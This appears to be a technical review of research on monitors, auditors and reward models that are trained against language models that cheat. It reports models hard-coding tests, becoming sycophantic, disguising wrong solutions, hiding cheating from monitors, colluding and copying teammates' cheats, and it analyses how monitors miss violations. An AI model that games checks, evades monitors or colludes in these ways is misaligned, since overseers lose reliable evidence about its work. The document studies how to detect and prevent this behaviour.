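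The exact reward also mattered. One version gave the prover a flat penalty for any solution that didn't fit its role, and otherwise rewarded it according to the monitor's score. The helpful and sneaky solutions then differed so much in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart. The monitor could do well by recognizing the style instead of finding the mistake, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is why its robustness stopped improving steadily.

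### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee's decoupled game largely avoided this loss of accuracy, because the translator gave the same answer as the frozen solver on 99.8% of 1,024 test problems. Kim and Lee ran two rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests the monitor had improved. The faithful translator's solutions also became shorter and more structured.

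The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the training reward doesn't consistently encourage the translator to make those errors easy to spot. When the solver's answer is wrong, the reward penalizes the translator for a version that the monitor rates as more convincing than average, but penalizes it more for a version rated less convincing than average.

### Updating the reward model

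Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores each answer. It works like a monitor that gives grades instead of flags. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, updated the reward model alongside the model it was scoring. Each step worked as follows:

1. The language model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem. The reward model scored them with the help of a reference answer, and the language model learned from the scores.
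2. A rule-based checker identified correct answers, and the method picked one of them at random. An assistant model rewrote it so that it reached a wrong answer.
3. The reward model learned to score the correct version above the wrong one.

In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers the rule-based checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers. It often rejected the others because it couldn't parse their format. The checker was therefore good for collecting correct examples but flawed as a source of rewards.

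Hong and colleagues tested the method on two small models. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of rewards | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper reports 38.91% for Qwen with the fixed reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%. Both figures are far below the original model's accuracy.

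The fixed reward model failed even though it had scored 89% on a separate test of recognizing correct answers. After about 120 steps, rewards rose to nearly 1 while accuracy on one benchmark fell sharply. The language model had found answers that scored well without being correct. When the reward model was updated, average rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy continued to improve. The reward model's test score hardly changed during training, so it was a poor guide to whether a language model could exploit the reward model.

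Updating the reward model clearly prevented a collapse, but the improvement over the rule-based checker was only about half a percentage point for each model. The method is also less adversarial than the games described earlier, because the wrong examples came from the assistant model and not from the language model's own outputs that had fooled the reward model.

Results for programs are similarly encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained code models of three sizes, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, against a model that wrote tests. The code models did as well as or better than models trained with human-written tests on standard programming benchmarks.

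### Training a monitor against a deliberate cheater

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used two stages in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. In the first, a model called the Hacker learned to get high scores from a frozen reward model without being caught by an Auditor. The Auditor learned to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers by examining the reward model's internal activity. An archive stored exploits that still fooled the Auditor. After a warm-up period, the Auditor was updated only while the Hacker was evading it, which gave the Hacker time to catch up.

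In the second stage, they froze the Auditor and trained a new model with the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

Here $R$ is the original reward and $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. The value of $\gamma$ is 3 for programming and 2 for the other tasks. With $\gamma = 3$, a reward of 10 falls to 7.3 if $A$ is 0.9 and to 0.08 if $A$ is 0.2.

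The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting visible tests, for instance by hard-coding their answers. "Retrained reward model" means that Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the Hacker's outputs instead of adding the Auditor.

| Measure | Before reward training | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | Auditor added |
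|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that gamed the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that passed held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor prevented almost all of the increase in sycophancy and about three-quarters of the increase in gaming, but gaming was still nearly five times as common as before reward training. Results for Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B were similar.

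Training against a capable opponent seems to have made the Auditor more useful. When Beigi and colleagues reduced the Hacker's incentive to avoid detection to a fifth of its usual strength, the final model gamed the tests 29.6% of the time instead of 18.4%. Cutting the archive from 1,000 examples to 250 raised gaming to 25.0%. Doubling the incentive reduced gaming slightly, to 17.5%, but fewer programs passed the held-out tests.

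The Auditor was frozen in the second stage, so it couldn't adapt to new exploits. Beigi and colleagues argue that it didn't need to, because the Hacker had already put it under more pressure than ordinary training would. This is plausible for a model with similar abilities and a similar amount of training, but a more capable model might find exploits that the Hacker never did.

### Fewer violations or better hidden ones?

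Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalizing a model when a monitor detects cheating in its written reasoning can make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested monitors that had access only to a small model's final output or internal activity. Simple fixed monitors mostly failed to stop the cheating, although better designs reduced it. A monitor's accuracy before training was also a poor guide to how well it worked during training, as it was for Hong and colleagues' fixed reward model.

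A fall in the number of flagged solutions is weak evidence of better behaviour. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a monitor with access only to the training record can't always distinguish cheating from honest success, because both can produce the same record. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a more accurate fixed monitor reduced the share of apparent improvements that an independent panel rejected, but the panel still rejected some throughout training.

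Letting the monitor learn can also fail if it and the model learn the same shortcut. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that this can happen when neither is checked against an outside standard. For example, Wang and colleagues point out that if one model writes both the programs and the tests, and can read the programs while writing the tests, it may learn to write trivial tests that its own programs pass. They therefore gave the two jobs to separate models with opposing rewards.

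The experiments above can reveal some hidden violations because they score solutions with checks that don't depend on the monitor's verdict.

| Experiment | Independent check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Ground-truth tests on held-out problems | Bugs that the tests don't trigger |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Known answers and timed human judges | Flaws too subtle to find in 45 seconds |
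| Kim and Lee | Known answers | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Hong and colleagues | Known answers on five benchmarks | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Beigi and colleagues, programming | Held-out tests and GPT-4's judgement of gaming | Gaming that GPT-4 doesn't recognize |

Concealment doesn't easily explain Agarwal and colleagues' result. They counted a wrong program as wrong whether or not the auditor objected, so fooling the auditor couldn't have lowered the error rate. Hong and colleagues also had an independent check in their benchmarks, which revealed the fixed reward model's failure while the scores it gave were still rising.

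The evidence on gaming is less certain. Adding the Auditor reduced gaming by 38.5 percentage points, but the share of programs that passed held-out tests rose by only 1.3 points. If both measures are accurate, most of the programs that would have gamed the tests either became ordinary failures or were already passing the held-out tests. But some may have gamed the visible tests in ways that GPT-4 didn't recognize. The held-out tests can't distinguish these possibilities, because undetected gaming and ordinary bugs can cause the same failures.

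## What if the labels that define a violation are wrong or missing?

If the labels are wrong, the game can settle on solutions that break the intended rules, and neither population gains by changing its strategy. An equilibrium can guarantee alignment only with the labels. If there are no outside labels, a model that is usually right can improve by checking itself, but its consistent mistakes may become permanent. A fairly small number of accurate checks can repair much of the damage, provided they catch the violations that the labels miss.

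### A gap in the test suite

Suppose the labels in the earlier hard-coding example come from ten hidden tests, and a program is labeled acceptable if it passes at least eight. The designer wants programs that work on lists of any length, but every test, visible or hidden, uses a short list. A new kind of program, the short-list program, tries every possibility on short lists and returns a fixed guess on long ones. Monitors earn 1 point when their verdict matches the label and lose 1 when it doesn't.

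| Program | Breaks the intended rule? | Label | Score when monitors follow the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honest | No | Acceptable | 8 |
| Disguised hard-coder | Yes | Violation | 0 |
| Short-list | Yes | Acceptable | 10 |

Short-list programs replace all the others. A short-list program that switches to honest work drops from 10 points to 8, and one that switches to hard-coding drops to 0. A monitor that tests these programs on a long list and flags them drops from 1 point to −1, because its correct flags count as false alarms under the labels. This is a Nash equilibrium in which every solution is a violation. The monitors make no mistakes according to the labels, but their true miss rate is 100%. The completeness and soundness proofs for prover-verifier games have the same limit, since they also define mistakes by the label.

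Wang and colleagues note that even carefully curated programming benchmarks typically have only three to five tests per problem, which makes such gaps easy to leave. Their training relies on 9,688 reference solutions, and if one is wrong, programs earn reward for reproducing its mistake.

Random errors do less harm than a consistent gap. Agarwal and colleagues extend their solver-auditor game to a judge who condemns a share $t$ of the violations it reviews and a share $f$ of the aligned answers. If the solver always carries out what it intends, it prefers to comply when

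$$q\,(t-f)\,(r_A-r_M) > \Omega$$

With the original penalty gap of 2 and a gain of 0.5, a perfect judge deters violations if the monitor audits more than 25% of answers. If the judge condemns 90% of violations and 10% of aligned answers, the threshold rises to 31%. If it condemns 60% of violations and 40% of aligned answers, even auditing every answer fails to deter violations unless the penalty gap exceeds 2.5. But if the judge relies on the short-list tests, $t$ is zero for short-list programs, so no audit rate or penalty deters them.

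### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin, in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study what happens when a model trains against a fixed, imperfect check. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward. They assume that the check accepts every correct answer but also accepts some wrong ones. If $p_G$ is the probability of a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability of an accepted error, the average reward is

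$$p = p_G + p_H$$

Training raises this sum without regard to how it divides. Let $h = p_H/p$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correctness then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_G}{dt} = (1-h)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dh}{dt}$$

The first term is the gain from having more answers accepted, and the second is the loss as accepted answers shift towards errors. When the second is larger, reward rises while correctness falls. The shift can also reinforce itself, because common errors have more influence on each update. In small simulations, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

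They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The answer has 12 digits, but the check covers only the last two. Every prompt includes a hint with the right last two digits and at least one mistake earlier, so the model can pass the check by copying the hint. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Training | Accepted by the check | Correct |
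|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Check alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Check, with audits of all accepted answers | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Check, with audits of half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Check, with audits of a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is correct. Each update then makes the audited errors less likely. An adjustment is meant to keep overall acceptance rising as before, so that the probability taken from those errors goes to correct answers. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took about 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all. Without the adjustment, the method improved more slowly but ended up slightly more accurate.

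This was an easy case for audits because the prompts offered one obvious trick, the audit labels were perfect, the model had already practised correct solutions, and every accepted answer had a chance of being audited. In a separate simulation, Moya and colleagues audited only a fixed subset of the possible errors, and accepted errors remained common when that subset was small.

A coevolving monitor can't replace the audits if it learns only from the check's verdicts. Two tasks can have the same check even though the correct answers to one are the accepted errors of the other. Training produces identical records for both, so the monitor can't tell them apart, and an update that removes errors in one task removes correct answers in the other. The proof rules out a guarantee for every possible task, but knowledge about a particular task can still help. Here, knowing that all 12 digits matter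 would be enough.

### Test scores and true value

Tests can also be a loose guide to quality across the board, without any single gap. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of models that each hold a fixed number of "beliefs". Each belief $b$ has a test signal $a(b)$, which is how good it looks to an evaluator, and a true value $v(b)$. In the basic version, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

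$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

which is 25% at $\rho=0$, 10% at $\rho=0.8$ and zero at $\rho=1$.

In each generation, test questions activate some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score $F$ is the average signal of those beliefs. Models leave copies in proportion to $e^{\beta F}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of selection. True value has no direct effect on copying.

Eicher tried correlations from 0 to 1, with 50 runs at each setting. The final share of deceptive beliefs averaged 34.7% at $\rho=0$ and was zero at $\rho=1$. Average true value rose from −0.03 to 0.40 over the same range, but average test scores stayed between 0.39 and 0.43, so they barely indicated which populations were harmful. Even at $\rho=0.8$, some deceptive beliefs could become permanent, and the number varied between runs. Stronger selection mostly made populations settle sooner.

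In a second version, beliefs came from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters, and the benign and deceptive clusters had equally good test signals on average. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, 31.8% of the final ones were deceptive. This comparison overstates the growth, because the final count includes any belief with a positive signal and negative value, including some from the other clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 30% of the initial beliefs, average true value fell to about zero, and when it supplied half, 55.3% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Adding random mutation allowed strong selection to raise test scores from 0.70 to 0.96, but true value remained slightly negative.

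Eicher also let the tests and the evaluator change over time. The table shows the difference from a population with fixed tests, and an asterisk marks differences that weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Change | Test score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| New questions target common deceptive beliefs | +0.010* | −0.060 |
| The evaluator's signal tracks value better over time | −0.101 | +0.048* |
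| Both, with mutation | −0.006* | +0.122 |

Changing the questions alone made the population worse. A better evaluator cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, and combining all three changes cut it by 8.7 points without lowering test scores. Eicher attributes this to the changes reinforcing one another, but didn't test them in pairs. The simulation also assumes that the evaluator gets better at recognising value. In real training, the most obvious source of that improvement would be better labels.

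### Can joint adaptation lock in shared errors?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that an evaluator may come to treat fake proofs as normal if it learns from the model's output without any outside reference. The evaluator reduces many qualities to one score, so a valid proof and a convincing fake may score the same, and training then pushes the model towards whichever is easier to produce. The survey offers this as a hypothesis, and most of its evidence concerns evaluators that someone else designed or trained.

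Cleaner evidence comes from models that label their own answers by majority vote. The model answers a question many times, and the most common answer becomes the label. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong majority reinforces itself. Training rewards the answers that agree with it, so they become more common and win the next vote by a larger margin.

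In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained on competition mathematics came to give the same answer on almost every attempt at a problem, while its accuracy fell to zero. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a model that learned to answer 0 to science questions regardless of the question. In one example, its reasoning correctly reached 68.4 grams of sucrose, but its final answer was 0, which earned full reward because every attempt gave that answer.

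Wrong labels don't always cause this much harm. Suppose the label is the most common of 64 answers, and it is wrong. If 16 answers match it, 4 are correct, and 44 are wrong in other ways, those 44 rightly earn nothing, so more than two-thirds of the rewards are correct. If all 64 answers match it, every reward is wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the reward errors across a batch have a shared component. Unrelated errors can largely cancel out, but a shared component pushes every update in the same direction.

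When a model trains on its own labels, the feedback loop seems to matter as much as the errors in the labels. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compared labels from the model being trained with majority labels from a frozen earlier version. The frozen labels made training much more stable, with similar performance, although they can't correct the earlier version's mistakes.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a counterexample to the pessimistic view. It trained one model to solve mathematics problems and verify solutions, without any outside labels. The verifier learned to accept solutions with the majority answer and reject those with the rarest answer. Training excluded a problem if the verifier rejected most of the majority-answer solutions it checked. The share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% with majority voting alone, but stayed above 90% with the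 verifier. The share of correct labels also rose from 75% to 88% with the verifier. For each of three models, final accuracy was on average about 5 to 6 percentage points higher than with majority voting.

Joint adaptation therefore risks shared errors but does not always produce them. However, three-quarters of the labels in that run were already correct at the start. In the competition mathematics run that collapsed, almost all the labels were wrong, and a verifier trained on them would probably have learned to prefer wrong answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that filters of this kind reduce the problem but still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

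### How much outside information is enough?

Independent evidence can help when labelled answers are missing. One option is to give more weight to votes that pass a check by an outside tool, but the tool must be able to check each answer and must make different mistakes from the model. *PROVE* (2026) uses verified evidence to train agents not to collude, where collusion requires both agents in a pair to accept. Two untrained agents colluded in 65.0% of episodes, and the rate fell to 8.5% when one of the two was trained. Training one agent may therefore be enough, although the test covered only ten held-out task sequences.

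A small set of trusted labels is more direct, and the 72 audits in the digit task show how few may be needed when violations are common and obvious. If only 1% of accepted solutions are violations, about 300 random audits are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The labels don't have to cover every case, as the Cooper method's incomplete but reliable checker showed. But they don't help with a gap they share, because the short-list program would pass any number of audits that used only short lists.

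Randomly reviewing unflagged answers also makes it possible to estimate how many violations the monitor misses. Agarwal and colleagues weight each reviewed answer by the inverse of its chance of review. Suppose the monitor passes 900 answers, the judge reviews 45 of them at random, and 3 turn out to be violations. Each answer had a 1 in 20 chance of review, so each violation counts as 20, which gives an estimate of 60 misses. With only 3 violations found, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about a dozen to more than 150.

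Incentives can discourage collusion, but they don't remove the need for outside information. Hiding a model's programs while it writes tests for them can stop it from writing trivial tests, but the tests then become generic. Wang and colleagues trained separate, opposed models, which produced better programs than a single model trained this way but still needed the reference solutions.

Random review can also deter collusion if each miss it exposes brings a penalty for both the solver and the auditor. Agarwal and colleagues draw the sample only after the answer and the flag are final. They also cite an old idea from the economics of law enforcement, that enforcers should be rewarded enough that they don't gain by colluding. If the judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers and recognises 90% of violations, an auditor that gains 0.5 by passing a violation needs a penalty of more than 11 to make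 flagging worthwhile.

Penalising only the solver could encourage violations. Suppose a colluding auditor passes every violation and flags half of the aligned answers, and the judge wrongly labels 10% of the aligned answers it sees as violations. A violation then has a 4.5% chance of being penalised, while an aligned answer has a 5.25% chance, so a heavier penalty makes violations more attractive. The auditor has to lose reward for flagging aligned answers as well as for passing violations. Agarwal and colleagues haven't worked out what equilibrium this arrangement would reach.

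## How do you measure whether a monitor generalises?

To measure whether a monitor generalises, a designer freezes it, runs it on solutions that played no part in its training, and compares its verdicts with ground-truth labels. The statistics are simple, but choosing where the test solutions should come from is harder, because a monitor that works on new solutions from a familiar source may still fail on solutions from another model or on solutions trained to evade it.

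### Estimating a monitor's average score

Chong and colleagues define generalisation as a strategy's expected score against opponents drawn from some distribution. For a monitor, the opponents are solutions. Let $g(m,s)$ be 1 if monitor $m$ gives the right verdict on solution $s$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $P$ be the distribution of solutions the designer cares about. The true score, and its estimate from $N$ random test solutions, are

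$$G(m) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[g(m,s)\big], \qquad \hat G(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g(m,s_k)$$

The variance of the estimate is the variance of a single score divided by $N$. If scores lie within a range of width $R$, their variance is at most $R^2/4$, which happens when half of them sit at each end. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat G - G| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{R^2}{4N\varepsilon^2}$$

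Suppose the designer wants an error below 5% of the range with 95% confidence. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.05R$ and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $N = 2{,}000$. The number of possible solutions doesn't appear in the formula, so 2,000 test solutions are enough whether there are thousands of possibilities or billions.

This bound is conservative because it holds for any distribution of scores. Hoeffding's inequality makes no stronger assumptions here but replaces the right-hand side with $2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2/R^2}$, which falls much faster as $N$ grows. In *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, Chong, Tiňo and colleagues reduce the number of tests further by treating the average of many independent scores as roughly normal. For an error of at most $\delta$, they need $z^2\sigma^2/\delta^2$ tests, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single score and $z$ is 1.96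 for 95% confidence.

| Method | Test solutions needed |
|---|---|
| Chebyshev's inequality | 2,000 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 738 |
| Normal approximation, largest possible variance | 385 |
| Normal approximation, monitor right 90% of the time | 139 |

The designer needs 738 violations to estimate a miss rate this precisely. If only 1% of solutions are violations, a random sample must contain about 73,800 solutions to include that many.

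Coevolution also produces many monitors, and the one that scores best on a test set probably does so partly by luck. By Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the estimates for 20 monitors within 5% simultaneously takes 1,337 test solutions. Retesting the best-scoring monitor on a fresh test set also solves the problem.

A difference between two monitors is easier to detect if both are tested on the same solutions. Suppose one catches 340 of 400 violations and the other catches 320. If each was tested on a separate sample, this gap is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. If both were tested on the same 400 violations, the designer can ignore every violation on which they agree. When the first monitor catches 30 that the second misses, and the second catches 10 that the first misses, the gap is 3.2 standard errors.

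The score inside the game can't replace such a test. Chong and colleagues coevolved strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a version with only 32 possible strategies, the top strategy in the population initially beat 52% of them on average. After 300 generations, the top strategy beat 19%. The populations had learned to cooperate, and among cooperators a strategy that would punish a defector scores the same as one that never would. Selection therefore favoured neither, and many populations drifted towards strategies that any defector could exploit. A monitor can lose its ability to catch violations in the same way once every solution complies.

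Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, compared each solution's in-game score with its score on every possible test. They could do this because they chose a problem with just 512 tests. In individual runs, the two scores were sometimes negatively correlated, meaning that solutions with higher in-game scores tended to be worse overall.

### Choosing what counts as success

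The average depends on which solutions the designer puts in the test. Chong and colleagues first used random test strategies and then replaced them with strong, diverse ones. To find each strong strategy, they drew a large random group, had all its members play one another and kept the winner. They did this 20 times so that the strategies would be less likely to share a weakness. In a version of the game with four levels of cooperation, evolved strategies that beat most random opponents did poorly against the strong ones. Twenty opponents can reveal a large drop but can't measure it well, since at $N = 20$ Chebyshev's bound allows an error of half the scale.

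The test population therefore determines what counts as success. Suppose three monitors have the same false-alarm rate but catch different shares of two kinds of violation from the earlier example. The designer expects 90% of violations to be disguised hard-coders and 10% to be patched programs.

| Share of violations caught | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised hard-coders | 95% | 70% | 65% |
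| Patched programs | 40% | 80% | 75% |
| Average over the expected mix | 89.5% | 71% | 66% |
| Worst kind | 40% | 70% | 65% |
| Nash mixture | 74% | 74% | 69% |

- **Average case.** Monitor A wins easily, provided the expected mix is right and stays that way.
- **Worst case.** Monitor B wins, because solutions can't push its catch rate below 70% by switching tricks. This test works for kinds of violation but not for single solutions, since one miss gives any monitor the lowest possible score.
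- **Nash mixture.** If solutions choose their trick to escape detection while the designer chooses the monitor, 62% of violations are disguised at equilibrium. A and B tie against that mixture. Using A on a random 15% of solutions and B on the rest catches 74% whichever trick the solutions use, which neither monitor can guarantee alone.
- **Pareto dominance.** One monitor dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. B dominates C, but this rule can't choose between A and B.

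The last two have practical drawbacks. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) points out that an equilibrium strategy may not perform well, and that the Pareto approach needs deterministic outcomes and often too many objectives. If each of 1,000 violations is a separate objective, hardly any monitor will dominate another.

Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, note that generalisation performance is another name for expected utility, the average-case target. Ordinary coevolution wasn't built to maximise this or any other known target, so a low average doesn't prove that coevolution has failed at what it does. They trained Othello players in five ways, with 120 runs of a million games each. The first score below is against random opponents, and the second is from a tournament among the trained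 players.

| Training opponents | Against random players | In the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| One coevolving population | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| One coevolving population and random players | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| Two coevolving populations | 80.0% | 46.2% |
| Two coevolving populations and random players | 86.4% | 51.3% |

Players trained against random players had the best average score but came next to last in the tournament. Random players are rarely strong. Of the 500,000 that Jaśkowski and colleagues generated, none scored 80% against other random players, a level that nearly all the training methods reached on average. Two coevolving populations, the arrangement closest to solutions and monitors, did worst on both measures until random players were added to the training. This is a reason to mix coevolving opponents with outside ones, though the evidence comes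 from a single board game and a very simple kind of player.

They also introduced the performance profile, which groups opponents by strength and plots a player's average score against each group. A designer could profile a monitor the same way, grading each test violation by how many other monitors miss it. Two monitors with the same overall miss rate may have very different profiles, and the one that fails only on the hardest violations is usually better.

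### A ladder of held-out tests

Each test in this table takes the monitor further from its training conditions, although the order is only approximate.

| Test | What a good result shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New samples from known solvers | The monitor hasn't just memorised its training examples | It may know only those solvers' habits |
| Held-out lineage | It recognises violations that evolved separately | All the lineages may share a starting model and tasks |
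| Held-out model or actor | It works on a source with different habits | Other sources may differ more |
| Later period | It has coped with the changes so far | The next change may be larger |
| Cross-play between separate runs | It learned more than its own partner's tricks | Every run may share the same design flaw |
| Re-attack test | It withstands solutions trained to beat it | A stronger or longer attack may succeed |

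A detector can perform much worse on a source it wasn't trained on. Tian and Rizoiu report that conventional propaganda detectors have an $F_1$ score (which combines misses and false alarms) of 0.84 to 0.92 on the state actor they were trained on and 0.52 to 0.55 on another.

Cross-play tests monitors from one training run on solutions from another. Five runs give five pairings of populations that trained together and 20 of populations that did not. If monitors catch 95% of violations from their own run and 60% from the others, much of what they learned was specific to the solutions they trained with. The results should average over whole populations, as Bader-Natal and Pollack do within a run, because a population's "best" member is usually defined by how it did against the opponents it happened to face.

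Of the six tests, only the re-attack test lets the solutions adapt to the finished monitor. The designer should report how the miss rate grows with training, since a monitor that is unbroken after 100 steps may still break before 10,000. The designer also has to check the passed solutions against ground-truth labels, because training may have made some of them comply, and counting those as misses would overstate the miss rate.

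Every test on the ladder needs acceptable solutions as well as violations, preferably from the same source. Otherwise, a monitor that flags anything unfamiliar would catch every violation from a new model and appear to generalise perfectly.

The labels also have to be right. Asking the models isn't enough, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that they didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. According to Efroni (2026), human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable too. Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This supplies plenty of reliably labelled violations, but the resulting miss rate applies only to the planted loopholes. An agent may also cheat in some other way, and the automatic label would then be wrong.

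### When test solutions resemble one another

The sample sizes above assume that test solutions are independent. Solutions from one lineage aren't, because they inherit the same tricks, and a monitor that catches one will probably catch its relatives. If $N$ solutions come in lineages of $k$ each, and the monitor's scores within a lineage have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

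independent solutions. Take 2,000 solutions from 20 lineages of 100, with a correlation of 0.3. They are worth 65 independent ones, and the margin of error from Chebyshev's inequality grows from 5% to 28%. The same number of solutions from 1,000 lineages of two would be worth about 1,540. It is therefore much better to sample a few solutions from many lineages than many from a few.

Solutions without a common ancestor can also be dependent if the agents that wrote them saw each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2%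 of those without one.

Removing duplicate programs wouldn't fix this. In one experiment, every agent who cheated used the same idea but wrote original code. A good monitor doesn't necessarily stop the copying either. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the team's record still cheated, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were labelled "rejected".

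The unit of sampling for testing a monitor should be the team or network, so all the work from one team should go into either the training set or the test set. If a team's work is split between the two, the test may include a trick that the monitor already saw in training, and it would then measure memory rather than how well the monitor handles new solutions.

### What zero misses can hide

A monitor that catches all 300 violations in a test may still miss some elsewhere. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the violations are independent, the chance of a perfect result is $(1-p)^{300}$. This is 5% when $p$ is 0.99%, so with 95% confidence the test rules out only miss rates above about 1%. If a monitor misses none of $N$ violations, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about $3/N$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 violations without a miss.

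Real tests are often much smaller. In the EvilGenie study, for example, GPT-5 caught all 12 confirmed cases, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22%. Vaid's reviewer missed one case in 172, which gives an upper limit of 2.7%. Both limits assume that the cases are independent. If the 300 violations came from 20 lineages, and the monitor would either catch or miss each lineage as a whole, catching all 300 would still be compatible with a miss rate of almost 14%.

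A low miss rate is also less reassuring when a solver can keep trying. If a monitor misses 1% of violations, a solver that attempts 100 independent violations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

### When violations are rare

The share of a monitor's flags that are correct depends on its miss rate, its false-alarm rate and prevalence, which is the share of solutions that are violations. Suppose a monitor catches 85% of violations and flags 10% of acceptable solutions. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 89% of its flags are correct. If only 1% of solutions are violations, then among 10,000 solutions it correctly flags 85 of the 100 violations and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 acceptable solutions, so about 8% of its 1,075 flags are correct.

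If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $c$ the share of violations caught and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

The prevalence of cheating varies widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists AI agents' average cheating rates over 25 scenarios. The table uses its December 2026 rates for three models. The rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal's (2026) account of the same tests, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The last column applies the monitor above to each model.

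| Model | Runs with cheating | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 93% |

The same monitor would be nearly useless as an automatic judge of one model and quite dependable for another, assuming its error rates stay the same across models. Only a test on held-out models can establish whether they do.

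Small differences in these rates mean little because many runs are near-repeats. According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios cover 11 environments and each variant runs five times. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol could easily be chance, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% could not.

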